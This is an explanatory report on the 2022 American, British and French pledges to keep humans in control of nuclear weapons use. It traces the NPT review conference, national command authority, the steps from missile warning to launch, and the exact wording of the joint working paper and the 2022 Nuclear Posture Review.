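# The 2022 American, British and French Statements on Human Control of Nuclear Weapons Use

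## Who can order nuclear use, and what happened in 2022

In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed in writing to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the commitment jointly in a paper for a treaty conference in New York, and the American and British governments also made it in their own defence documents. Each version is about a sentence long and is not legally binding. Specialists call such statements declaratory policy, meaning what a state says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons.

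### The treaty and its conferences

The New York conference reviews the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which dates from 1968, took effect in 1970 and includes almost every state. The treaty is a bargain between states that had nuclear weapons and states that did not. The terms of that bargain take up only a few articles of the full text, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

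Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon States agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Under Articles II and III, all other parties agree not to make or acquire such weapons and to accept inspections (which the treaty calls safeguards) by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, Article IV protects their right to civil nuclear energy and commits other parties to help where they can, and Article VI obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

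Much of the disagreement at NPT meetings is about Article VI, which commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, for which it sets no date. It is hard to prove that a government has failed to negotiate in good faith. Since the parties agreed in 1995 to continue the treaty indefinitely, the states without nuclear weapons have also been unable to use the prospect of its expiry in bargaining.

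Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Diplomats call them the "P5" because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon States. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads across all nine states in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian.

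Article VIII provides for a conference to review how the treaty is working, and in practice the parties aim to hold one every five years. The treaty contains no procedure for these conferences. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the parties adopt new rules for each one and divide the work among main committees. The conferences often meet at UN headquarters, but according to the European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021), they are meetings of the treaty's members, who pay for them.

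A review conference aims to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single state can block it. Wan's *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* describes the negotiations in August 2022. Three main committees covered disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, each with a smaller subsidiary body, and none of the six bodies agreed on a text. The committee chairs therefore issued papers on their own authority. The conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, used these to write a draft final document, which was revised twice in closed sessions and small groups. Nearly every delegation could accept the third version, but Russia rejected it. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

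An objection need not be formal to block a final document. In 2026 the president of the NPT Review Conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his draft forward for adoption because he judged that there was no consensus. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that this was the third conference in a row to end without a final document, and that the last one dates from 2010.

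Any party or group of parties can submit a working paper to set out a position. The paper needs nobody else's agreement and binds nobody. The three governments made their joint promise on human control in a working paper, so the promise stood even though the conference adopted nothing.

They listed it under risk reduction, the diplomats' term for measures that lower the chance of nuclear war through crisis, accident or misjudgement without cutting arsenals. The heading itself was contentious. Wan reports that many states without nuclear weapons worried that talk of risk reduction distracted from the nuclear-weapon States' lack of progress on disarmament.

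### Who can give the order

The President of the United States can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent, a power known as sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, military leaders may advise the President but must then transmit and carry out the order, and neither they nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. The only limit is that officers have no duty to obey an unlawful order, though the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

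The source of this power is less settled. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the President's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, first codified in 1948 when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision on atomic weapons to the "Chief Executive".

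In Britain, the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021) states that only the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use and adds that this "ensures that political control is maintained at all times". The UK government's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* (2026) repeats the rule. Gower (2020), a former Royal Navy officer, writes, however, that until submarines took over from bombers in 1968, initial authority to release the weapons lay with the Prime Minister, ministers named as deputies or, in an extreme emergency, the Royal Air Force commander of the bomber force.

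France gives the decision to its President, and French officials stress its political basis more than their allies do. The French defence ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* derives the President's unique responsibility from his election by direct universal suffrage. France's *National report pursuant to actions 5, 20 and 21* (2022), submitted to the same August conference, lists "political control of nuclear weapons" first among the principles of French deterrence. A decree published by the French defence ministry (2007) creates an inspector who checks, among other things, that the President can engage the nuclear forces at any moment and that nobody can use them without an order from him or a lawful successor.

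That decree reflects the two requirements of any nuclear command system, that the weapons work when the leader orders it and at no other time. It also shows how much still depends on other people and on equipment when "only the President" can give the order. The rules in all three countries specify who decides, but not how a warning reaches that person, who interprets it on the way, or what happens to the order afterwards.

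### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collective name for the people, procedures and systems that do this surrounding work. The American version is the easiest to follow from public documents. It consists, on one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In a missile attack they would come into play roughly in this order:

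1. Infrared satellites detect the launches, and ground radars pick up and track the incoming missiles.
2. A warning network combines the data and assesses whether an attack is really under way. It looks for agreement between two sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, so that one faulty sensor cannot produce a convincing alarm alone.
3. The President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options.
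4. The President decides. The briefcase that a military aide carries, the "football", reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. If time allows, the President can ask US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, for something different.
5. The President proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on him, and the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.
6. Strategic Command passes it to the forces over links built to survive an attack, including hardened satellites and aircraft that relay messages to submerged submarines. The crews launch.

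Missiles launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that, after allowing for the mechanical steps, the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

That figure applies if the President wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. He could also wait, since American submarines might survive an attack. Britain's whole force is designed for waiting. All its missiles are on submarines, and the boats on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, according to the UK government. France keeps at least one armed submarine at sea at all times to answer a surprise attack. So the pressure to automate is probably strongest in the American system, especially in the steps before the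 President decides. Critics of prompt launch point out that errors in those steps gave the United States several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War.

Writers on automation have terms for a person's role in such a process. The terms are easiest to understand when applied to a single step, such as the moment after a computer has indicated that an attack is under way and before the warning goes to the President.

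- With a human in the loop, the process stops at that step until a person acts. The warning goes nowhere unless an officer confirms it.
- With a human on the loop, the process carries on by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The warning goes up automatically unless the officer cancels it in time.
- With the human out of the loop, the warning goes up and nobody has the chance to stop it.

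Each term describes human involvement at one step, but the process leading to nuclear use has many. A system could keep a human in the loop at the launch decision and have none in the sorting of the radar data that led to it. The statement "we keep a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless the speaker specifies the step. Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee much thought. Software that fuses data, interprets it or proposes options for a person who decides is known as decision support. A leader with eight minutes and one machine-made assessment fully meets the definition of being in the loop, but may have little else to go on. The exact wording of the 2022 pledges matters because they differ over which steps they cover.

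### The sequence in 2022

- 3 January: the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon States issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and that nuclear weapons should serve to defend, to deter aggression and to prevent war.
- 24 February: Russia, which had put its name to that statement seven weeks earlier, invaded Ukraine.
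- 15 June: the British Ministry of Defence published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, with a promise to maintain "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons.
- 29 July: this is the date on the joint working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). The three governments reaffirmed the January statement, condemned what they called Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" and included human control in a list of risk-reduction measures. China and Russia were not among the paper's sponsors.
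- 1 to 26 August: the Review Conference met and broke up without a final document.
- 27 October: the US Department of Defense published the unclassified text of its Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear policy and the first since 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) records. It contains the American promise to keep a human in the loop.

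The statements came close together partly because of scheduling. The Review Conference was due in the spring of 2020, but the pandemic delayed it four times. The Pentagon was due to produce a posture review because a new administration had taken office. These deadlines don't explain why the drafters included a sentence on human control, which at first sight seems unnecessary. American policy had reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President since 1948. France had decreed in 2007 that use without a presidential order must be impossible, and Britain had restated in 2021 that only the Prime Minister can order use.

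The American, British and French leaders already held the sole power to order nuclear use when their governments put a commitment to human control in writing, between mid-June and the end of October 2022. The governments may have done so simply to record existing practice. They may have wanted to look responsible in contrast to Russia, in front of a conference that was bound to judge all five nuclear-weapon States. Or they may have seen that artificial intelligence was coming into warning and planning systems and decided to set a limit early. The dates give some support to each explanation.

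## The joint working paper for the 2022 treaty conference

The joint working paper is the only 2022 text on human control that France, the United Kingdom and the United States all put their names to, so its wording is the closest thing to a common position. It is three pages long and has eight numbered paragraphs. According to a note on the first page, the UN issued it "without formal editing", so the wording is what officials from the three governments agreed. This makes it fairer to draw conclusions from small choices of wording, though officials negotiating a joint text also leave things vague because they run out of time or cannot agree.

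### Where the sentence stands

The paper's title, "Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States", refers to all five of those states, although only three wrote it. In the first paragraph the three governments reaffirm the leaders' statement of 3 January 2022 and describe the practices that follow as examples of how they are carrying it out. Much of the paragraph is about Russia. They condemn its war against Ukraine and call on it to end its nuclear threats and to "recommit – in words and deeds" to the January statement. They criticise no other government and never name China.

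In the next section, on disarmament, the three governments support arms control treaties that each side can verify, a ban on nuclear tests, and talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs. They stand by their security assurances to states without nuclear weapons and promise to keep studying how states could eliminate their arsenals in a way that others could check. The section contains no figures for cuts and no dates.

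Human control comes up only in the next section, on risk reduction. The governments open that section by rejecting nuclear threats made for coercion or blackmail. They say that a state should consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, and they accept that risk reduction does not replace disarmament. Then they offer to work with others on measures "that the Review Conference could endorse", and give nine examples:

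- (i) preserving the record of non-use since 1945
- (ii) dialogue among states with nuclear weapons, and between them and states without
- (iii) openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets
- (iv) not targeting nuclear weapons at any other state's territory
- (v) procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh options in a crisis
- (vi) measures to keep weapons safe, secure and under "persistent positive control", so as to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations
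- (vii) human control
- (viii) secure communication channels between the capitals of the nuclear-weapon States
- (ix) research and talks on how to verify future disarmament

The last three paragraphs of the paper deal with inspections, civil nuclear energy and cooperation with other states and civil society.

Items v, vi and vii concern the inner workings of nuclear command, while most of the others concern what governments tell each other or declare in public. Item v is about giving the leader time to decide, item vi is about preventing weapons from going off without an order, and item vii is about keeping people in the process that produces and carries out the order. Human control does little good if the leader has only two minutes to decide, so the promise in item vii depends partly on the one in item v.

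The verbs also differ. In most items the governments report what they already do ("we continue", "we maintain") or would like to do ("we seek", "we are ready"). They say what they *will* do only on targeting and human control. Item vii is therefore a fairly firm commitment compared with most of the list.

It is less clear whether the conference, by endorsing item vii, would have welcomed the conduct of three states or set a standard for all five nuclear-weapon states. The governments wrote all nine items mainly as statements about themselves. They "encourage other States to do likewise" on openness, but ask nothing of other states on human control.

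### The sentence, phrase by phrase

In item vii, a single sentence, the governments promise, "Consistent with long-standing policy", to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Employment" is the official word for using a nuclear weapon in conflict. The words "informing and executing" appear again in the American Nuclear Posture Review published that October.

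The opening phrase of item vii presents the commitment as existing policy. The governments cite no document or date for that policy, and they refer to a single policy although each of the three has its own. The claim is easy to accept for the decision to use nuclear weapons, which all three had long reserved for the President or Prime Minister. It is harder to check for the steps before and after that decision, which the published rules barely cover. So either the three governments also had unpublished policies on those steps, or item vii goes further than their existing policy.

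In the phrase "human control and involvement", "control" demands more than "involvement". Controlling a process means being able to direct or stop it, while a person can be involved merely by watching a screen as it runs. If the governments meant that every critical action needs both, "involvement" is redundant, because nobody can control a process without being involved in it. It seems more likely that they wanted to allow steps in which a person takes part but does not strictly control what happens. They also avoided the stricter phrase "in the loop". A human on the loop, who can only cancel an automatic process, would arguably satisfy item vii.

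Item vii does not specify who should be in control, because "human" covers an elected leader, a junior officer at a radar station and a technician who restarts a server. The broad term is sensible in a sentence about warning and launch, where leaders do very little of the work.

"Informing and executing" is the most specific part of the sentence and probably the most important. Informing covers the steps that lead up to a decision, and executing covers the steps that follow it. Oddly, the sentence does not directly cover the decision itself; the governments take for granted that a human makes it. Most people who hear that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons probably picture a leader choosing whether to launch, but in item vii the governments mainly promise human control over the steps before and after that choice.

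The governments then limit the promise to "critical" actions, without defining "critical" or giving a test for it. The word "actions" may narrow the promise further. An officer who confirms a warning has clearly performed an action, but it is less obvious that a program has done so when it gives a radar return a score of 0.3 and moves on to the next.

The word "sovereign" allows one sentence to cover two presidents and a prime minister without naming any office. It also makes clear that each state decides for itself, so the joint paper cannot be read as hinting at joint control. France in particular would have had reason to care about that, though the paper does not show who asked for the word. "Decisions concerning employment" is broad enough to include a decision not to use nuclear weapons. It probably does not include decisions short of use, such as raising the alert level or sending submarines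 to sea, although an adversary might react strongly to either.

The paper never mentions artificial intelligence, in item vii or elsewhere, and the words "automation", "computer" and "cyber" do not appear in it. A promise of human control implies an alternative to humans, and in 2022 the obvious one was software. But the promise would apply equally to a simple automatic switch.

### A missile warning from sensor to launch

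A worked example best shows the effect of these choices. Suppose an infrared satellite detects what looks like a missile launched toward the United States, and the American process follows the steps described in the previous section. The table marks which part of item vii applies at each step.

| Step | What happens | Wording that applies | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A satellite registers the heat of a launch and a radar picks up the missile | "informing", if the action is critical | Whether a person must check what a sensor reports or discards |
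| Assessment | A network combines the data and officers judge whether the attack is real | "informing" | Whether a person must examine the data or only approve the conclusion |
| Conference | Commanders brief the President and explain the options | "informing" | Whether software may draft or rank the options |
| Decision | The President chooses | "sovereign decisions" | Who decides, since the sentence names no office |
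| Order | The President proves his identity and the order goes to the forces | "executing" | Whether a relay may pass the order on without an operator |
| Launch | Crews fire the missiles | "executing" | Whether anything after firing counts |

The last row shows that the sentence could not apply literally to every action. A ballistic missile guides itself once it has left its silo or submarine, and at the start of the process a satellite detects heat without anyone telling it to. The governments needed a word like "critical" because a promise of human control over *all* actions that inform and execute a decision would have been false.

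The word "critical" is a problem because it has two plausible meanings that give different results. On one meaning, an action is critical if the decision could not go ahead without it. Engineers build warning systems so that few actions are critical in this sense. The American network draws on many satellites and radars, and the President would still get a warning if any one of them were removed. A government that used this test could automate each component in turn and truthfully say every time that the component was not critical.

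Under the other meaning, which covers much more, an action is critical if a mistake in it could change the decision. Suppose the network includes a program that removes false detections caused by sunlight on cloud before any officer sees the data. The program would not be essential, because officers could work without it, though more slowly. But if it wrongly removed a real launch, the officers would have nothing to assess, and the President would never join a conference. If it wrongly kept twenty reflections, they might look like a salvo. The second test would require a person to supervise the program quite closely, though the first would not require anyone to look at it.

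Something similar could happen in the conference. Software might reduce a book of war plans to three recommended options, each with a casualty estimate. The commander who reads them out and the President who picks one are both human and both involved, but whether they control the step depends on whether either has time to ask what the software left out. With less than ten minutes for the whole conversation, they may not. Britain could keep the same promise much more easily because its submarines are at several days' notice to fire, which would give people time to go back to the data.

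The three governments can keep this commitment without settling these questions. Each decides for itself which actions are critical, and item vii doesn't require it to report that decision or give others a way to check it. An outsider could accuse one of them of breaking the commitment only if it removed people from a step that everyone agreed was critical, such as the officers' assessment of whether an attack is real or the crew's part in the launch.

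### How the three governments presented the paper

On 1 August 2022, the day the conference opened, ministers of the three states issued a joint statement, published by the UK government as *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022). The ministers give the working paper one sentence, presenting it as an account of responsible practices and of how they will carry forward the January statement. They condemn those who threaten nuclear use for blackmail, call on Russia to end its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric", and discuss Iran and North Korea, but do not mention human control.

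The ministers' text was short, but its line on the record of non-use since 1945 repeats item i of the working paper almost word for word, and it also restates the security assurances from the disarmament section. It omits item vii, which suggests that in August 2022 the governments did not regard that item as one of the paper's main selling points.

French and American speeches support the same conclusion. Main Committee I, which dealt with disarmament, held its first debate on 4 August. According to the NPT Review Conference's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022), Hwang, for France, spoke about strategic risk reduction and listed openness about doctrine, dialogue between political and military leaders, and tools for communicating in a crisis. Scheinman, for the United States, said that risk reduction deserved special attention at the conference. The record does not show either of them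 mentioning human control. Because it condenses the speeches, it could have omitted a passing reference, but it would probably have included a point that either speaker stressed.

Scheinman said that the United States was not developing nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons or missiles with both nuclear and conventional roles, and had no nuclear-armed land-based missiles outside its own territory. He added that two other nuclear-weapon States, by which he evidently meant Russia and China, could not make the same claims. He did not include human control in this list, though it would have been an obvious addition if Washington had wanted to use it as a point of difference.

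In the first 23 speeches of the debate, nobody is on record as citing the three governments' paper or the promise in item vii. Belgium and Finland recommended a different paper on risk reduction, the "nuclear risk reduction package" of the Stockholm Initiative, a group to which Finland belongs. Cuba came closest to the subject when its delegate complained about the automation of conventional weapons and their growing links with nuclear systems, giving this as one example of the nuclear-weapon States' failure to honour the treaty.

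The Palestinian delegate, Sayej, objected to the premise of the working paper. She said it was not for the conference to assess whether the nuclear-weapon States were behaving responsibly, because "the mere existence of nuclear weapons was irresponsible". A delegation that takes this view has no reason to discuss the wording of item vii. Other delegations were willing to consider risk reduction but wanted it tied to disarmament.

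### Human control in the conference drafts

Delegates negotiated the details of risk reduction in Subsidiary Body 1, a smaller group under Main Committee I. It met in closed session, as Wan notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three governments proposed item vii there without success or never proposed it. The drafts are public and are listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference*. Subsidiary Body 1's text went through three versions between 12 and 17 August, and Main Committee I absorbed it on 19 August. The first draft of the final document appeared on 22 August and two more on 25 August.

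The NPT Review Conference's *Draft Report of Subsidiary Body 1* (2022), the first draft from that body, already listed eight risk-reduction measures for the nuclear-weapon States, including lower alert levels, crisis-proof communication lines and declarations of restraint. The list did not mention human control, but it did address new technology. It would have required the nuclear-weapon States to reduce weaknesses arising from "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" and avoid any use of them that could increase nuclear risks. The main committee's draft of 16 August (NPT Review Conference, 2022) covers alert status, nuclear threats and the January statement, but it does not mention human control either.

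The last version is in the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), dated 26 August. Its passage on risk reduction includes several ideas similar to those in the three governments' list. The nuclear-weapon States would have committed to keep their weapons untargeted, seek more time for leaders to decide, set up reliable communication lines and talk more about doctrine. These ideas were widely discussed, so the three governments cannot take sole credit for them. The passage includes nothing similar to item vii, on human control. If an earlier draft did include human control, it was no longer among the risk-reduction commitments in the last version.

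The commitment on technology had meanwhile weakened. On 12 August the nuclear-weapon States were to avoid dangerous uses of new technologies, but two weeks later they were only to discuss the "potential implications of emerging technologies". Acheson (2022), in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 17, No. 6*, a bulletin from a disarmament campaign, wrote on 16 August that most governments wanted to strengthen the drafts, while those that possess nuclear weapons or support possessing them wanted to put off commitments. Acheson is a committed opponent of nuclear weapons, but the change in the technology clause fits this account.

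A sentence on human control would have been a natural way to give the clause some content. Delegates were discussing how new technologies might affect nuclear risk, and three of the nuclear-weapon States had just promised in a working paper to keep people in control of warning and launch. The drafts of 12 and 26 August do not connect the two subjects. The three States had not connected them either, since their working paper covers human control without mentioning technology.

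### The end of the conference

By the last week of the conference, few observers expected agreement. On 23 August the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022) reported disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the treaty's three areas of work. Three days later only Russia was blocking agreement. According to Wan, however, Austria and the Philippines were disappointed with the president's text, and the New Agenda Coalition, six states that press for faster disarmament, would have joined the consensus only "reluctantly".

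Russia raised its objections only on the last day and called the passages it disliked "blatantly political". It wanted changes to the passages on Ukrainian nuclear sites and to the text on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine security assurances when it gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory. The other states refused. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* adds that one of the disputed paragraphs stressed that Ukraine's own authorities needed to control the nuclear sites. Nothing in these accounts suggests that risk reduction or human control played any part in the breakdown.

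The delegates did agree to hold the next conference in 2026 and to set up a working group on improving the review process. The president's text went into the records as a working paper, with the same standing as the one the three governments had submitted on 29 July.

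## The American pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review

In October 2022, two months after the conference closed, the American government repeated the promise in its own Nuclear Posture Review. The Pentagon commits in the review to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and says it will do so "in all cases". The 25-page review lists its main decisions near the front, such as retiring one type of bomb and cancelling one type of missile, but the list does not include human control.

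### Where the pledge stands

The pledge comes on page 13, at the end of a paragraph about nuclear escalation that nobody intended. The paragraph belongs to a passage on managing escalation, inside a chapter on how to deter particular countries. The drafters build up to the pledge roughly like this:

- American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert. They are ready every day, but under several layers of control and with safeguards against a misinformed, accidental or unauthorised launch.
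- The warning sensors are reliable enough to give the President time to gather information and weigh the options.
- In the "most plausible scenarios" there would be time for full deliberation.
- The United States can launch under attack, meaning that it can fire before incoming warheads land. It does not rely on doing so, because its forces could take a first blow and still respond.
- In all cases, a human stays in the loop.

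In that order, the pledge reads as the last of several reassurances for people who fear that a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The context also strengthens the words "in all cases". Three sentences earlier the Review refers only to plausible scenarios, so "all cases" presumably includes implausible ones, such as an attack that leaves the President almost no time. Automation would be most tempting in that situation, so "in all cases" is the most demanding part of the sentence.

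In the next paragraph, the Pentagon rejects lowering the missiles' alert level, a remedy that many people with the same worries want. It argues that lower alert could tempt an adversary to strike, or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure. It does promise to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, the command system and the warning network, as Congress had directed. Unlike the pledge, that review gives outsiders some chance to examine how the system works.

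### Decision support on page 22

The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the text of the review. The closest phrase is "advanced decision support technology", which the Pentagon lists among the ways to protect the next generation of the nuclear command, control and communications system. The list is in a short passage nine pages after the pledge.

The two passages are compatible, since decision support leaves the decision to a person. But the Pentagon counts attack assessment, the adaptation of nuclear plans and the leaders' conference among the system's essential functions, and all three contribute to the President's decision. Software that helped with any of them might be performing an action "critical to informing" him. The Nuclear Posture Review does not say whether such software would, and neither passage refers to the other.

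The phrase "in the loop" does little to clarify the pledge, because the drafters put it in quotation marks and left it undefined. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Department of Defense adopted a definition in 2012 under which a weapon system has a human in the loop if an operator must select the specific targets and authorise the attack. That definition fits the launch decision reasonably well, but it does not fit much of the "informing" that the pledge covers, such as the work of a warning-centre analyst, who selects no targets.

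### The American sentence and item vii

The Pentagon's sentence closely resembles item vii of the joint working paper, in which the three governments had promised human control in July. The two sentences have identical wording in the middle but begin and end differently.

| Working paper, July | Posture review, October | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with long-standing policy" | "In all cases" | The American sentence claims no history and allows no exception |
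| "human control and involvement" | a human "in the loop" | The process must wait for a person, but "control" disappears |
| "all actions critical to informing and executing" | The same words | Nothing, and "critical" is undefined in both |
| "sovereign decisions" | "decisions by the President" | The American sentence names who decides |
| "concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "to initiate and terminate" it | The American sentence expressly covers ending nuclear use |

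It is hard to say which promise is stricter. Item vii arguably allows a person's role to be limited to cancelling an automatic process, but that person would not count as "in the loop" in the American sentence. However, an officer who must press a key before a warning goes further is in the loop even if he cannot check the warning. He would be involved, but it is doubtful that he would have control.

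The word "terminate" extends the pledge to a President's decision to end a nuclear exchange. By then, the command system might have lost satellites, headquarters and many of its staff. The Pentagon requires the system to work during and after a nuclear attack, so the pledge also applies when people are scarcest and an automatic backup would be most useful. Item vii is worded loosely enough to cover the same situation, but it doesn't clearly do so.

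### Which text came first

Two other phrases appear in both documents. The three governments recognise a "special charge to be responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon's review applies the same words to the nuclear-weapon States in general. Both texts also refer to "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", ten identical words that are unlikely to have been drafted independently. The three governments write of time for "leaders", and the Pentagon of time for "the President".

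The review matches the working paper in subject as well as phrasing, and its page 13 covers all four topics in items iv to vii of the paper. The paragraph that ends with the pledge covers time to decide, accidents and human control. The next paragraph covers targeting, and in it the Pentagon says that its missiles are aimed at the open ocean day to day.

The simplest explanation is that the three governments adapted American language for three states, so that "the President" became "leaders" and his decisions became "sovereign decisions". The dates are consistent with this. Kimball (2022), in *Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that the White House sent Congress the classified defence strategy on 28 March, four months before the date on the working paper, and that officials said the nuclear review was an annex to it. Another small clue is that item ix uses "to include"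 for "including", a habit of American officials that recurs in the review. But the working paper also has "honour" and "behaviour", so either British officials or the UN's typists also worked on the text.

This evidence does not prove that the United States drafted the sentence. The classified version has not been released, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained the pledge in March. The public version came out three months after the joint working paper, and *Biden’s Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies* (Bugos, 2022) cites media reports that the Pentagon rewrote at least parts of the strategy after Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could have copied the sentence from the working paper into the review over the summer. Both texts could also derive from an older American document, or from drafts the three governments prepared for the conference when it was due in 2020.

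The order affects how we explain why the promise came in 2022. If American officials wrote the sentence in 2021, while working on the review, it can't have been a response to the invasion, and they at most reused it for the conference. If they wrote it for the conference in the summer of 2022, a wish to stand apart from Russia becomes a much more plausible motive. The overlap in wording fits both accounts, although the March date makes the earlier one slightly more likely.

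### How the Pentagon made the review

Leonor Tomero, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy, lost her post in 2021, and Richard Johnson oversaw the review after her. In *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review*, the Arms Control Association argued that the administration's choices about structure and staffing were making it harder for President Joe Biden to reach his goals. The article cited an unnamed Pentagon official who thought it "not likely" that anyone would offer the President the two most far-reaching policy changes as options.

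Those two changes were no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, and sole purpose, a declaration that the weapons exist only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, to retaliate against one. The two policies are similar in practice, but a declaration of the weapons' purpose does not restrict what a President may do with them in the way that no first use does. Biden had supported sole purpose in a 2020 article, subject to consultation with the armed forces and allies.

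When he presented the review at an Atlantic Council event on 1 November, Johnson described the process differently from the unnamed official (Atlantic Council 2022). He described months of talks with allies in Europe and Asia, which he called "nuclear speed dating". Each department then said which option it preferred, the Pentagon forwarded the options to Biden, and Biden chose. Alexandra Bell of the State Department added that the press had reported a decision while officials were still discussing threats and had not yet turned to policy. The group also considered narrower changes. In written answers to the Senate, General Cotton said that it had looked at replacing "extreme" circumstances with "existential" ones as the condition for nuclear use (The Washington Times 2022).

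Biden kept the "extreme circumstances" wording. The Pentagon says in the review that both no first use and sole purpose would carry "an unacceptable level of risk", because competitors are acquiring non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale and some allies are especially exposed to them. The review keeps sole purpose as a goal. Even insiders can confuse these policies. At the same event, Cindy Lersten, from the agency that maintains the warheads, said that the United States had a no-first-use policy, and Johnson corrected her.

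A promise to keep a human in the loop was far easier to make than a promise of no first use. No first use would have reduced what a President could threaten, and allies who rely on that threat would have felt less safe. The pledge governs only how information reaches the President and how his orders go out, so it takes no protection away from any ally. Johnson and Bell did not connect the two when they explained the decision, and the pledge should not be treated as a substitute for no first use. Still, the administration gave up little by making it, compared with other kinds of restraint it could have announced in 2022.

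The public waited nearly seven months for an unclassified version. At an event transcribed by Brookings (*The 2022 National Defense Strategy*, 2022), Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the classified strategy had gone to Congress early so that members could compare it with the budget, even though this put it ahead of the White House's National Security Strategy, which was published only in October. Bugos thinks that the rewriting after the invasion probably caused some of the delay as well. Some of the contents came out sooner. On 5 August, during the treaty conference, *'Sole Purpose' Policy Didn't Make It Into Nuclear Posture Review* (Hadley, 2022) reported that Kahl had confirmed that sole purpose was not in the review.

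### Was the pledge new?

Every administration since Bill Clinton's has produced a posture review, and specialists compare each one with the last. Tomero (2022), writing after she left the Pentagon, found in *NPR 2022 Recognizes Importance of Risk Reduction* that the 2022 review was much closer to Donald Trump's 2018 review than to Barack Obama's 2010 review, although it repeats the 2010 statement that the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Her main complaint about risk reduction was that the Pentagon had presented old practices as policy. She noted that the practice of aiming missiles at the ocean began in the 1990s, and that each land-based missile carries a single warhead because of the force requirements of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces.

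The human-control pledge appears to be the first in a Nuclear Posture Review. Tomero does not discuss it, and the American entries in the Arms Control Association's fact sheet begin with the working paper of August 2022 and mention neither the 2010 nor the 2018 review. In 2021 an American commission on artificial intelligence had recommended a narrower pledge, that only humans can authorise nuclear use.

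The verb "maintain" implies that humans were already in the loop, even if the promise to keep them there was new. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review calls ocean targeting a "longstanding practice" and describes compliance with the law of armed conflict as longstanding policy. It does not describe human control that way, even though the three governments had done so in July. This may be an accident of drafting. If it was deliberate, American officials may have been surer that an existing policy covered the decision itself than that one covered every critical step.

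### Reception

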